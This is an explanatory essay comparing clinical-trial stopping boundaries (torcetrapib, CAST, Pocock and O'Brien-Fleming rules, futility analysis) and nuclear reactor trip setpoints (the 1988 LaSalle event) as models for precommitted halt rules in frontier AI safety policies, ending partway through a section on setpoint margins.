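# Clinical trial stopping rules and reactor trips as models for AI triggers

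## What a precommitted halt consists of

A halt rule is written before an activity starts and specifies what reading or event should stop it. A clinical trial can end early if too many patients on one treatment die, and a nuclear reactor shuts itself down when an instrument reading passes a fixed limit. Since late 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have published policies that set levels of ability at which they would add safeguards or hold back. Anyone who writes or judges such a policy faces the problem of settling in advance what will count as a reason to stop later, when stopping will be expensive. Medicine and nuclear engineering faced this problem earlier.

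### Two halts

In 2006 Pfizer was running ILLUMINATE, a trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes 15,067 patients who took either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. An independent board compared the deaths in the two groups every month. In early November it told Pfizer that it saw no reason to stop. A month later, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 taking atorvastatin alone. According to DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006), the board reported this to Pfizer early on the morning of 2 December, and at four that afternoon the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned that Pfizer would end the trial. Nobody at Pfizer had seen the figures before that day, according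 to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007).

The other halt took minutes. On 9 March 1988 a technician at the LaSalle nuclear station in Illinois opened the wrong valve while testing a water-level instrument on the Unit 2 reactor. The resulting pressure pulse made other instruments show low water, and both pumps that drive water through the core shut off. The *Augmented Inspection Team Report* (1988) from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) follows the event almost second by second. Power dropped from 84 percent to about 40 percent of the reactor's rating and held there for a few minutes. Then it began to swing between 25 and 50 percent on the control-room recorders, every two or three seconds. The operators knew that the core could become unstable in this condition. They tried to restart a pump, failed, and were preparing to shut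 the reactor down by hand when the neutron flux (the flow of neutrons through the core, which tracks the rate of fission) reached 118 percent and the protection system shut the reactor down automatically.

ILLUMINATE was a randomised trial, meaning that chance alone decided who received torcetrapib. The two groups therefore started out alike, and a gap in deaths too large to be explained by luck pointed to the drug. Pfizer was the sponsor, the company or institution that runs and usually pays for a trial. An interim analysis is a planned look at the results before the trial is complete. A data monitoring committee (DMC) reviews those results split by treatment; many trials, including ILLUMINATE, call it a data and safety monitoring board. CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025), a set of recommendations on running trials, uses "external" only for a committee that works independently, outside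 the sponsor's organisation. *Decisions About Early Termination*, by Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, lists three grounds for ending a trial early: the treatment is doing harm, it has already been shown to be beneficial, or the trial is unlikely to answer its question.

A reactor trip responds only to danger. Inside the core, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, and a trip, or scram, inserts the rods rapidly to end the chain reaction. The setpoint is the instrument reading at which a trip starts. Trips still occur in ordinary operation. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 30, 2024* (2024) records one that took a reactor from full power to zero at 6:24 a.m. and was reported to the regulator before 9 a.m.

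### The five parts

A clinical trial stop and a reactor trip both involve a measured quantity, a boundary, a person or system that checks the quantity against the boundary, an action and a condition for restarting. If a rule omits any of these, someone has to improvise it when the halt may be needed.

The measured quantity deserves the most suspicion, because a rule can track something closely related to the danger and still miss the danger. Torcetrapib changed cholesterol levels as Pfizer had hoped. Barter and colleagues report that after a year, HDL had risen by 72 percent and the harmful LDL had fallen by 25 percent, while the risk of death rose by more than half. A board that monitored only cholesterol would have thought the drug was working. The LaSalle reactor had a second trip, fed by the same detectors, that smoothed the flux signal over about six seconds to approximate the heat in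 the fuel. With the pumps off, it was set to act at 51 percent. The smoothed signal peaked at around 45 percent, so this trip never acted, while the trip that used the raw signal did.

The boundary is the value that counts as too much. For the LaSalle trip, it was a flux of 118 percent. In trials, it is usually a limit on how likely the result would be by chance. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* describes a trial of insulin dosing in intensive care that set its boundary at a P value of 0.017, meaning the difference in hospital deaths had to be so large that chance alone would produce it less than 1.7 percent of the time.

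A person or instrument must then read the measure. In ILLUMINATE, the board did this while Pfizer remained blinded. At LaSalle, two instrument channels read the measure, and both had to trip before the rods moved. At the start of the event, the technician's error sent a false low-water signal into only one channel, so it caused a "half scram", an alarm with no shutdown.

The action should be as definite as the trigger. When a reactor trips, the control rods go into the core. Pfizer announced that it was stopping every torcetrapib trial, and investigators began telling patients to stop taking the drug. Neither action had to wait for an explanation, and almost a year later researchers still could not say why torcetrapib killed people.

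The restart condition is easily left until last, as it was at LaSalle. On 17 March, eight days after the trip, the NRC's regional office sent the station's owner a letter requiring the office's agreement before the reactor could run again. The NRC's *Preliminary Notification of Event or Unusual Occurrence* (1988) lists the letter's requirements: a review of the operators, the equipment and the procedures, and extra sampling for signs of fuel damage. The station also adopted a new procedure, a manual scram whenever both pumps stop. The office gave its permission at 10:45 that night. The conditions were sensible, but the regulator set them after the event and under some time pressure. Torcetrapib had no restart because Pfizer abandoned the drug.

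### Automatic in one field, advisory in the other

The two models differ most in what happens once a reading crosses the boundary. At LaSalle, the reactor tripped without anyone having to agree. In a trial, a crossing starts a discussion. In the insulin trial, a statistician who does not know which group is which first compares the raw death rates. If the difference crosses the boundary, the statistician adjusts for how ill the patients were at the outset and tests again. The board learns which group is which only if the adjusted difference also crosses the boundary, and it then considers recommending a halt if the data show clear harm. The trial's steering committee makes the final decision. If it refuses to halt, the ethics committee is told and the two sides meet.

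Stopping rules in clinical trials normally inform a committee's judgment rather than halt the trial automatically. *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials* describes statistical stopping rules as guidelines that help a board decide, not as absolute rules. Under the FDA's draft guidance, as summarised in King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), a committee's main responsibility is to recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. *HALT-IT*, the protocol for a trial of a drug against gastrointestinal bleeding, requires the committee to find proof "beyond reasonable doubt" before it shows unblinded results to those in charge. The protocol gives mathematical rules heavy weight but says they cannot define such proof on their own.

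There are good reasons for leaving this room for judgment. Morain and colleagues point out that staff may be in closer contact with patients in one group than in the other, so a higher rate of reported harm may reflect better reporting. A committee can ask about that, which a reactor's trip circuit cannot do. The word "non-discretionary" fits the reactor trip far better than a DMC's boundary. A trial does remove discretion over when the analysis happens, which number is computed and who sees it.

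### Why people bind themselves in advance

Cost and hope distort judgement at the moment of decision. The Spokesman-Review reported that Pfizer had said it was spending about $800 million on torcetrapib. Patient Care's *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster* recalls an upbeat executive telling investors, earlier in the week of the halt, that the company was getting ready to seek approval. Both the spending and the optimism would have weighed on Pfizer's managers if they had been the ones reading the monthly counts through the autumn, when the gap was presumably narrower and easier to dispute. Pfizer did stop within a day, so the episode is not evidence that its managers judged badly.

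At LaSalle, the inspectors found that the operators "did not want to scram the plant if they did not have to", and the plant's procedures gave them little else to go on. In 1984, four years before the event, General Electric, which built the reactor, had advised owners to insert control rods immediately after a pump trip. LaSalle's owner never wrote this precommitment into its procedures because calculations made it look unnecessary. They had given the core a decay ratio of 0.60, meaning that each swing in power should be only 60 percent as large as the one before. At a ratio of 1.0, the swings never die away. After the event, the NRC concluded in *Information Notice No. 88-39* (1988) that the calculation was not a reliable sign of stability.

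Operators may also have little time, as at LaSalle, where they had about seven minutes. They spent the first half minute checking that the pump trip was not a sign of something worse, then turned to the feedwater heaters, which had begun to shut off and were sending cooler water into the core. Once the swings started, they considered four options: inserting the rods in sequence, inserting a preselected group of rods, restarting a pump, or scramming. Their procedures told them to leave the unstable region but not how. Meanwhile, the swings were growing much larger than the control-room recorders showed. The inspectors estimated from a high-speed recorder, which the operators could not consult, that flux was swinging by at least 100 percentage points when the reactor tripped. No fuel limit had been exceeded, and the inspectors found no damage.

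The last reason to set the limit in advance is that people who already know the result can choose a limit to suit it. Early randomised trials were open to this. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* describes how the investigators or the funder usually monitored the data themselves, often with the running results widely known and no accepted numerical criteria. Someone who knows that the count is 82 deaths against 51 can set the limit at a gap of 30, which would stop the trial, or 35, which would let it continue, and defend either as prudent. People can also choose an explanation that supports the decision they want. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, so a hopeful reader might have proposed continuing with the patients whose pressure stayed low, but the later analysis found the excess deaths mainly among patients with below-median blood pressure.

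The drawback of committing to a rule early is that whoever writes it knows less than the person who will have to apply it. Clinical trials address this by letting a committee interpret the boundary. Reactor operators address it by revising the rule between events, as LaSalle did with its new scram procedure, but not during them.

### Halts, warnings and safeguards in AI

A frontier developer produces a model through a training run, a computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well and can last for months. The developer can pause the run, save its state and resume later. A capability evaluation is a test of what the model can do, and a capability threshold is a described level of ability at which the developer's policy requires new safeguards or a halt. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such levels tripwires and gives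 as one example the ability to advise a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Evaluations at the time were much easier, and might only test whether a model could answer questions about such weapons. It was reassuring if a model failed, but a pass left it unclear whether the model could give that advice. Karnofsky proposed adding far harder tests, in which a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as building the weapon.

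Evaluation results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes the model look less capable than it is, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring neutron flux for a reactor trip.

Much of what is called a stopping rule in AI is really something else, such as a discretionary halt or a warning level. A discretionary halt is a decision somebody makes at the time, like the LaSalle shift engineer's order for a manual scram, which came seconds too late to matter. The decision may be excellent, but nobody can rely on it beforehand. A warning level alerts people but doesn't stop anything. At LaSalle, the local power alarms had been flashing on and off for two minutes before the trip.

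For AI, the most important distinction is between a halt rule and a rule that only requires more safeguards. Karnofsky's "if-then commitments" are mainly rules that require safeguards. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development "if needed" to ensure that they are. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that setting thresholds beforehand keeps decisions from becoming ad hoc. Under the brief's approach, a crossed threshold calls for deeper inspection and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. Such a commitment becomes a halt rule only when the safeguards are missing and the delay clause takes effect. Work can then restart once the safeguards exist, but the commitment may not make anyone responsible for declaring them missing. Özcan's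 *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared AI with nuclear energy, pharmaceuticals, food and aviation. It found that the other industries test for predefined conditions and often prescribe specific action, while AI developers watched for a loosely defined state that might lead to a loosely defined response.

A feature of clinical trials or reactor trips transfers to AI only if the conditions that make it work in its original field also hold for AI. The LaSalle trip could safely act without human approval because detectors read the flux continuously, engineers had analysed what a trip at that level would mean for the fuel, and inserting the rods ends the swings. AI capability evaluations are run only occasionally, and nobody has an equally firm account of how a given score relates to harm. Pfizer could be kept blind because an outside data monitoring committee held the death counts, whereas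 a frontier developer that runs its own evaluations sees the results first.

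## How a clinical trial sets its stopping boundary

The insulin trial described above set its boundary at a P value of 0.017, about a third of the 0.05 that researchers usually accept as significant. A trial normally needs a stricter threshold if its results are analyzed more than once. Statisticians have several ways of setting how strict the threshold should be at each analysis, and the choice can determine whether the same data stop a trial or let it continue.

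### The problem of repeated looks

If a drug does nothing and investigators test it once, at the end of the trial and at the 5 percent level, they have a 5 percent chance of seeing a "significant" difference by luck. This is the false-positive rate, or type I error rate. If they instead test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they have five chances of a false positive, and the rate rises to about 14 percent. With ten tests it is about 19 percent. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated these rates in 1969. They also found that, for normally distributed data, the chance of a significant result within the first 50 tests is about 32 percent, and that a significant result is eventually certain if testing never stops.

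Five independent tests would give a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive, and ten would give 40 percent. The real figures are lower because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results are correlated. The correlation between the test statistics at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the smaller amount of data to the larger. The correlation with the final result is therefore 0.89 at 80 percent of the data and 0.45 at 20 percent. Statisticians use these correlations to calculate how much repeated looks raise the false positive rate and how to correct for it.

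*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial in which the true success rate was 30 percent in both groups. The difference between the groups was not significant with 142 patients in each. With 143 in each, one group had 29 successes and the other had 45, giving a P value of 0.042. At the end of the trial, the groups again differed by 16 successes, but the P value was 0.212.

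The simplest correction is to apply a stricter test at every look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing at 1.07 percent on each of ten looks brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5 percent. He also wanted the number and timing of the looks fixed in the protocol beforehand, because the calculation depends on them.

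### Three boundaries for five looks

Statisticians usually state a stopping boundary as a value of z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). In a single test, a z of 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a P value of 0.05.

Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary uses the same z-value at every look. For five looks, a statistician raises the boundary from 1.96 until a trial of a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of crossing it at least once, which gives a boundary of 2.41.

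Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming set a boundary on a different quantity, B, which is z multiplied by the square root of t, the fraction of the planned data collected so far. B is a running total to which each new batch of patients adds an independent amount, and it equals z at the end of the trial. O'Brien and Fleming used the same boundary for B at every look. With five looks, that boundary is 2.04, so z has to reach 2.04/√t, which is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last. A treatment that crosses at the first look already has the full lead it would need at the end, so it would still finish at or above the boundary if the remaining four-fifths of the data showed no difference.

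The Haybittle-Peto boundary is a rule of thumb in which investigators use one strict threshold at every interim look, commonly a P value of 0.001, and the ordinary 0.05 at the end. The interim looks use so little of the 5 percent allowance for false positives that many investigators don't adjust for them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, reproduces an example in which the committee used this principle to review the data about once a year and the investigators did not adjust the final P values.

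| Look | Share of planned data | Pocock: z (P) | O'Brien-Fleming: z (P) | Haybittle-Peto: z (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) | 3.29 (0.001) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) | 1.96 (0.05) |

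Pocock's boundary makes it easy to stop early but harder to succeed at the final analysis. A completed trial with a z of 2.2 fails under Pocock's boundary but succeeds under either of the others. Investigators must also plan for more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. In *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, a reanalysis of a multiple myeloma trial, a Pocock design needed 838 patients and an O'Brien-Fleming design needed 702.

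In a Brazilian stroke trial, the choice of boundary determined whether enrolment stopped early. The trial tested thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot, and Ciolino and colleagues describe its monitoring plan. The investigators planned for 690 patients and first looked at the results when 174 had completed 90 days of follow-up. Their boundary at that look was a one-sided P value of 0.0125. The result was 0.004, so they stopped enrolment. An O'Brien-Fleming boundary at a quarter of the data would have been about 0.000007, and the trial would have continued. The early result held up, at least in the short run. The odds ratio in favour of thrombectomy was 2.24 at the interim look and 2.28 when the investigators included all 221 patients enrolled by then.

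### Spending the error rate

The values in the table hold only for five evenly spaced looks, but committees meet when their members can, and patients do not enrol on schedule. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets replaced the fixed list of boundaries with a spending function, α*(t). It gives how much of the false-positive rate a trial may have used once it has collected a fraction t of its planned information. For a trial that counts deaths, t is usually the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned, so a year with few deaths raises t very little.

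In *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes*, the function starts at zero and rises to α, the overall error rate, when t reaches 1. At each look, the statistician calculates how much the function has risen since the previous look, then sets the new boundary so that a useless treatment's probability of first crossing it at this look equals that increase. If the committee meets at 53 percent of the information instead of 50, the statistician enters 0.53 and gets a slightly different boundary. The timing must not depend on the results. If a committee calls an extra meeting because the last result was close, the calculation no longer strictly guarantees the error rate.

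Lan and DeMets gave a function that closely imitates the O'Brien-Fleming boundary:

α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability α/2. For a one-sided test at α = 0.025, z is 2.241. Halfway through the trial, √t is 0.707 and z/√t is 3.17. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.17 with probability 0.00076, and doubling this gives 0.0015, so the trial has spent about 6 percent of its 0.025. If this is the first look, the boundary for the test statistic is 2.96.

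*An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* gives a matching function for Pocock's boundary, α ln[1 + (e − 1)t]. At the halfway point it comes to 0.0155, ten times the O'Brien-Fleming figure. Real protocols use boundaries consistent with the O'Brien-Fleming figure. *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy*, the protocol for a trial in stomach-cancer patients, has one interim look at half the planned events. It sets the two-sided boundary at 0.003 there and at 0.049 in the final analysis, so a single look at that point with such a strict boundary leaves the final boundary close to the usual 0.05.

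### Why harm needs less evidence

These calculations use the same standard of proof for benefit and harm, but participants have more to lose if the treatment is harmful. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) notes that committees usually require less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example.

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors gave these patients drugs to suppress the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would reduce deaths. CAST tested this assumption. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, in an open phase. The trial then randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, assigning them to either that drug or a placebo. Every randomised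 patient had therefore responded to treatment by the measure doctors used in their clinics.

The CAST investigators' *Preliminary Report* (1989) covers results up to 30 March of that year, after an average follow-up of ten months. Of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests together numbered 33 in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped both drugs in April and continued the trial with moricizine. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) gives a fuller count of 63 deaths among 755 patients taking either drug and 26 among 743 taking a placebo.

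When two groups are equal in size and deaths are fairly rare, z is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of their total. For the 56 and 22 deaths in CAST, this is 34 divided by 8.8, or about 3.85. For torcetrapib's 82 and 51 deaths, it is 2.7. If CAST's figures had appeared at the first of five planned looks, they would have crossed the Pocock and Haybittle-Peto boundaries but not the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which would have required the 78 deaths to split at least 60 to 18.

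A claim of benefit warrants that much caution because doctors and regulators will act on it for years, they need to know how large the benefit is, and a mistaken early stop usually rules out another trial against placebo. Stopping for harm needs much less evidence, since patients go back to the care they would have had anyway, and doctors don't need to know exactly how dangerous a drug is to stop giving it.

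Investigators can write this difference into the boundaries. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* is the protocol for a trial of chloroquine, hydroxychloroquine and an antiviral combination, with interim looks at 25, 50 and 75 percent. The boundaries for serious adverse events are Pocock-like, with z at 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36. Those for benefit are O'Brien-Fleming-like, with z at 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36. At the first look, a z of 3 would be grounds for stopping if it pointed to harm, but not if it pointed to benefit. According to the protocol, the boundaries differ because the trial was not meant to prove harm definitively.

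A committee can require too little evidence of harm before stopping a trial. FDA warns that repeated checks for harm produce false alarms, just as repeated checks for benefit produce false signs of benefit. It also says that more evidence of harm is worth waiting for when the treatment seems to be working on the main outcome but a possible side effect emerges, because doctors will need to weigh one against the other. In CAST, the drugs were already in wide use, so the result had to persuade doctors to stop prescribing them. Morain and colleagues make a similar point about stopping for futility, that clinicians used to a treatment may not believe a small trial.

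### Futility and conditional power

A futility rule is a rule for stopping a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit if it continues. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result given the data so far. To calculate it, the statistician has to assume something about the patients still to come:

conditional power = 1 − Φ((c − B − θ(1 − t))/√(1 − t))

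In this formula, c is the final boundary, B is the running score defined earlier, and θ is the average z that the assumed effect would produce in a complete trial. Suppose a trial is halfway through with a disappointing z of 0.5, so B is 0.35. Its designers gave it a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect they hoped for, which makes θ 3.24 if that effect is real. Conditional power is 51 percent if the remaining patients respond as the designers hoped, 4 percent if they continue the trend so far, and 1 percent if the drug has no effect on them.

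Ciolino and colleagues report that investigators typically call a trial futile when conditional power falls below 10 or 20 percent. The trial in the example is futile under two of the assumptions and has an even chance of success under the third. If a futility rule gives a percentage but not the assumption, the people reading it can choose the assumption afterwards, and so choose whether the trial counts as futile.

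Statisticians can also set futility boundaries directly on the results. SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke, had four interim looks. Its plan allowed the investigators to stop for futility if the P value was above a threshold, which fell from 0.949 at the first look to 0.293 at the fourth. They stopped the trial after the fourth look, with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled. In the end, 20.5 percent of patients on intensive control had a good outcome, compared with 21.6 percent on standard control.

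The choice of spending function also affects whether a trial stops for futility. The myeloma reanalysis used the hazard ratio, which is the rate at which patients on the new treatment got worse or died divided by the rate for patients on the other treatment. Values below 1 favour the new treatment. At the second look under the O'Brien-Fleming design, the ratio was 0.87, just below the futility line of 0.88, so the trial would have continued. Under the Pocock design, the ratio was 0.88, above the line of 0.85, so the same trial would have stopped.

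SHINE's futility rule was non-binding, meaning that the committee could overrule it. Stopping for futility slightly lowers the false-positive rate, because it ends some trials of useless drugs that would otherwise have shown a benefit by chance. With a non-binding rule, the statistician ignores this reduction when calculating the boundary for benefit, so the committee can continue past the futility line without pushing the false-positive rate above the promised level. With a binding rule, the statistician uses the reduction to make the boundary for benefit a little easier to cross. If the committee then continues past the futility line anyway, the false-positive rate rises above the promised level.

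A binding futility rule often lowers the false-positive rate only slightly. If a trial tests once at the end, at a one-sided 2.5 percent level, but stops halfway if the new treatment is behind at all, its false-positive rate falls from 2.5 percent to 2.47 percent. Making such a mild rule binding takes away the committee's freedom to override it for almost no benefit, although the reduction grows as the futility line becomes more aggressive. Whether binding or not, a futility rule will sometimes stop a trial of a drug that works. In this example, that happens about once in 90 trials if the drug is as effective as hoped.

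The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, generally recommends non-binding stopping rules. According to its draft guideline, published in the US as the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), this is because the decision to stop is usually not algorithmic and may depend on safety or other outcomes.

### What early stopping does to the estimate

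Stopping boundaries control how often investigators wrongly conclude that a treatment has a benefit, but they don't prevent investigators from overestimating a real benefit. Investigators stop a trial early when the results look extreme, and extreme results are usually partly due to luck.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials on the same questions. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If the relative risk were 0.80 in the completed trials, a 20 percent reduction, it would be about 0.57 in the stopped trials, a 43 percent reduction. The gap was widest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome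 events, and having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference.

Many statisticians thought this overstated the problem. In *Stopping Clinical Trials Early for Benefit* (2009), Freidlin and Korn had argued that a well-designed monitoring plan keeps the distortion small once a trial has gathered about half of its information. In a letter responding to Bassler's paper, Goodman, Berry and Wittes objected to using completed trials as the benchmark. They argued that completed trials include those whose early results were poor by chance, so their average understates the true effect.

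How much early stopping exaggerates a treatment's benefit depends on which trials are counted. A trial might have a 90 percent chance of detecting a true relative risk of 0.80 and include one interim look at the halfway point, with the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.96. About a quarter of such trials stop at that look, and their estimated relative risk averages about 0.71, compared with about 0.82 for those that continue. On the logarithm of the relative risk, the scale statisticians use, the average exaggeration is 55 percent among the trials that stop but only 7 percent across all trials run under the plan.

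Freidlin and Korn's defence is therefore stronger for the monitoring plan as a whole than for a single trial that a doctor reads about because it stopped. The objection to using completed trials as the standard is correct, but accounting for it changes the relative risk by only 0.02 in this case. Bassler's larger gap makes sense if many trials stopped with little data. At the first of five looks under Pocock's boundary, a trial of this treatment could stop only if its observed relative risk was 0.69 or lower, however modest the true effect.

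In its E20 guidance, the ICH asks sponsors to plan estimates and confidence intervals that correct for the interim looks. It also asks that the first look come late enough to give adequate information on safety, because a trial that stops early for benefit has followed fewer patients for less time. The FDA expects a committee to recommend stopping for benefit only when the data are compelling, under a statistical plan that both the committee and the trial's leaders have accepted.

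The FDA's 2006 guidance on data monitoring committees stays in effect until the agency finalizes its new draft, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. The ICH opened its E20 guideline for consultation in June 2025. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists a different guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, as the one the ICH adopted in final form in June 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the ICH adopted E20 at its next meeting, in November 2026.

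### What the method assumes

Every number in this section depends on an outcome defined before the trial began. CAST counted deaths and cardiac arrests. Counting irregular heartbeats instead would have misled its investigators, much as cholesterol readings alone would have misled the torcetrapib board. A trial also spends its error rate according to the fraction of its planned outcome events that have occurred, so investigators need both the definition and the planned total to measure its progress.

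The method also needs a comparison group. Some harms are so distinctive that a single case can point to the drug. FDA gives the example of agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of certain white blood cells. But elderly patients have heart attacks even without the drug, so heart attacks implicate it only if they occur at a higher rate than in the control group. In CAST, 56 of the 730 heart-attack survivors given the drugs died. Those deaths might have been attributed to the disease if there had been no placebo group, in which 22 died. A developer comparing an AI model's score with a fixed threshold has no such group, so the developer has to work out which scores are dangerous when setting the threshold.

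Random allocation also gives z a known distribution when the treatment does nothing, with known correlations between looks, provided the trial has a reasonably large number of patients whose outcomes do not affect each other. Without that distribution, the boundaries of 2.41 and 4.56 would not correspond to known false-positive rates. The method deals only with error that shrinks as data accumulate. The error from weak elicitation in an AI evaluation does not shrink this way, so asking thousands of extra questions would only give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

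Finally, the treatment has to stay the same. Patients who enter in the first year and the third must be testing the same drug at the same dose, or their results do not belong in one running score. Even a leak of interim results can make the stages of a trial less comparable, by changing who enrols or how well patients keep to the treatment. In FDA's edition of E20, the ICH asks sponsors to look for unexplained differences between stages. Training changes a model between evaluations, so its developer can't simply add this month's results to last month's and treat the total as more evidence about the same model.

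## How a reactor sets its trip point

Researchers in a clinical trial find out that a drug is dangerous by comparing two groups of patients, but a reactor has no comparison group, so engineers must work out which readings are dangerous before the plant starts up. They start with the damage they want to prevent and calculate the core conditions that would cause it. Then they set the trip point short of those conditions to allow for instrument errors and delays. One example is the trip on high neutron flux in a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor.

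### From damaged fuel back to the setpoint

The fuel is uranium dioxide pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes called cladding. Water under high pressure flows past the tubes and carries the heat away. As power rises, small bubbles form on the hottest tubes and improve the cooling by stirring the water. If power rises much further, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the metal. The cladding can then heat up by hundreds of degrees within seconds and fail, releasing radioactive material into the water.

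Engineers measure the distance from this point as the ratio of the heat flow at which the steam film would form to the actual heat flow. They calculate the first figure with formulas fitted to experiments on electrically heated rods. The experimental results scatter, so a ratio just above 1 isn't safe enough. For one long-used formula, the minimum ratio is 1.30, which gives a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that no steam film forms on the hottest tube.

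Engineers calculate this ratio from power, pressure, temperature and flow, since no instrument in a working core measures it, so the safety limit is a set of curves. Salem Study System's *TS 2.0*, an unofficial study guide to the Salem plant in New Jersey, gives the limit there as a combination of thermal power, pressure and the highest coolant temperature. If the plant exceeds it, operators have an hour to bring the reactor to hot standby, with the chain reaction stopped but the coolant still hot. The US regulation on these limits, which dates from 1968 and is reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, defines safety limits by the physical barriers that keep radioactivity in. It also requires automatic settings that correct a problem before the plant reaches a safety limit.

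Engineers turn the curves into a single flux reading by simulating the accidents that could raise power, such as a control rod withdrawn by mistake or a rush of cold water into the core. Each simulation assumes that the trip signal comes at a chosen value, called the analytical limit. The value is acceptable if the simulated core stays within its safety limits every time. For Westinghouse plants, the analytical limit is typically 118 percent of rated power. The boiling water reactor at LaSalle also tripped at 118 percent, but that was its setpoint rather than its analytical limit, and its safety analysis was different.

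| Level | Typical value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Curves of power, pressure and temperature | Beyond this, the cladding may lose its cooling |
| Analytical limit | 118% | The safety analysis assumes the trip signal comes here |
| Allowable value | About 111% | The highest trip point that a periodic test may find, in older practice |
| Nominal setpoint | 109% | Technicians set the instrument to trip here |
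| Normal operation | Up to 100% | Rated power |

Plants differ slightly. Salem Study System's *TS 3/4.3* lists a flux setpoint of 109 percent, with an allowable value of 110, and a second setpoint of 25 percent for low-power operation. A reading of 60 percent is harmless in normal operation, but during startup it would mean that something had gone badly wrong. Another trip responds to how fast the flux is rising, whatever its level.

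Flux is a useful measure because it responds quickly. According to an NRC document on a plant with four protection channels, some power surges are too rapid for pressure and temperature instruments to detect. That plant also trips at 109 percent and uses thermal signals, fed to the same trip unit, as a backup.

The nine percentage points between normal operation and the setpoint leave room for ordinary power fluctuations and instrument noise. A setpoint of 102 percent would in theory protect the fuel better, but it would cause spurious trips, which are shutdowns that occur when the dangerous condition is absent. Each one interrupts electricity generation and cools the plant suddenly.

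The limits are legally binding. They become an attachment to the plant's operating licence once the Commission approves them, according to an NRC account of technical specifications. If the safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the licence limit is 1,325.

### Turning instrument error into margin

A flux instrument set to trip at 109 percent may trip when the true power is higher. The detector may read low, the electronics may have drifted since the last calibration, or the calibration equipment may have been slightly off. NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) accepts one method of accounting for these errors, from the International Society of Automation (ISA) standard *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018). Plants may use another method if they can justify it to the regulator.

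The method treats random errors and biases differently. A random error may push the reading up or down, and independent random errors seldom all reach their worst values in the same direction at once. Engineers therefore square them, add the squares and take the square root. A bias always pushes the same way, so they add it in full:

margin = √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃²) + bias

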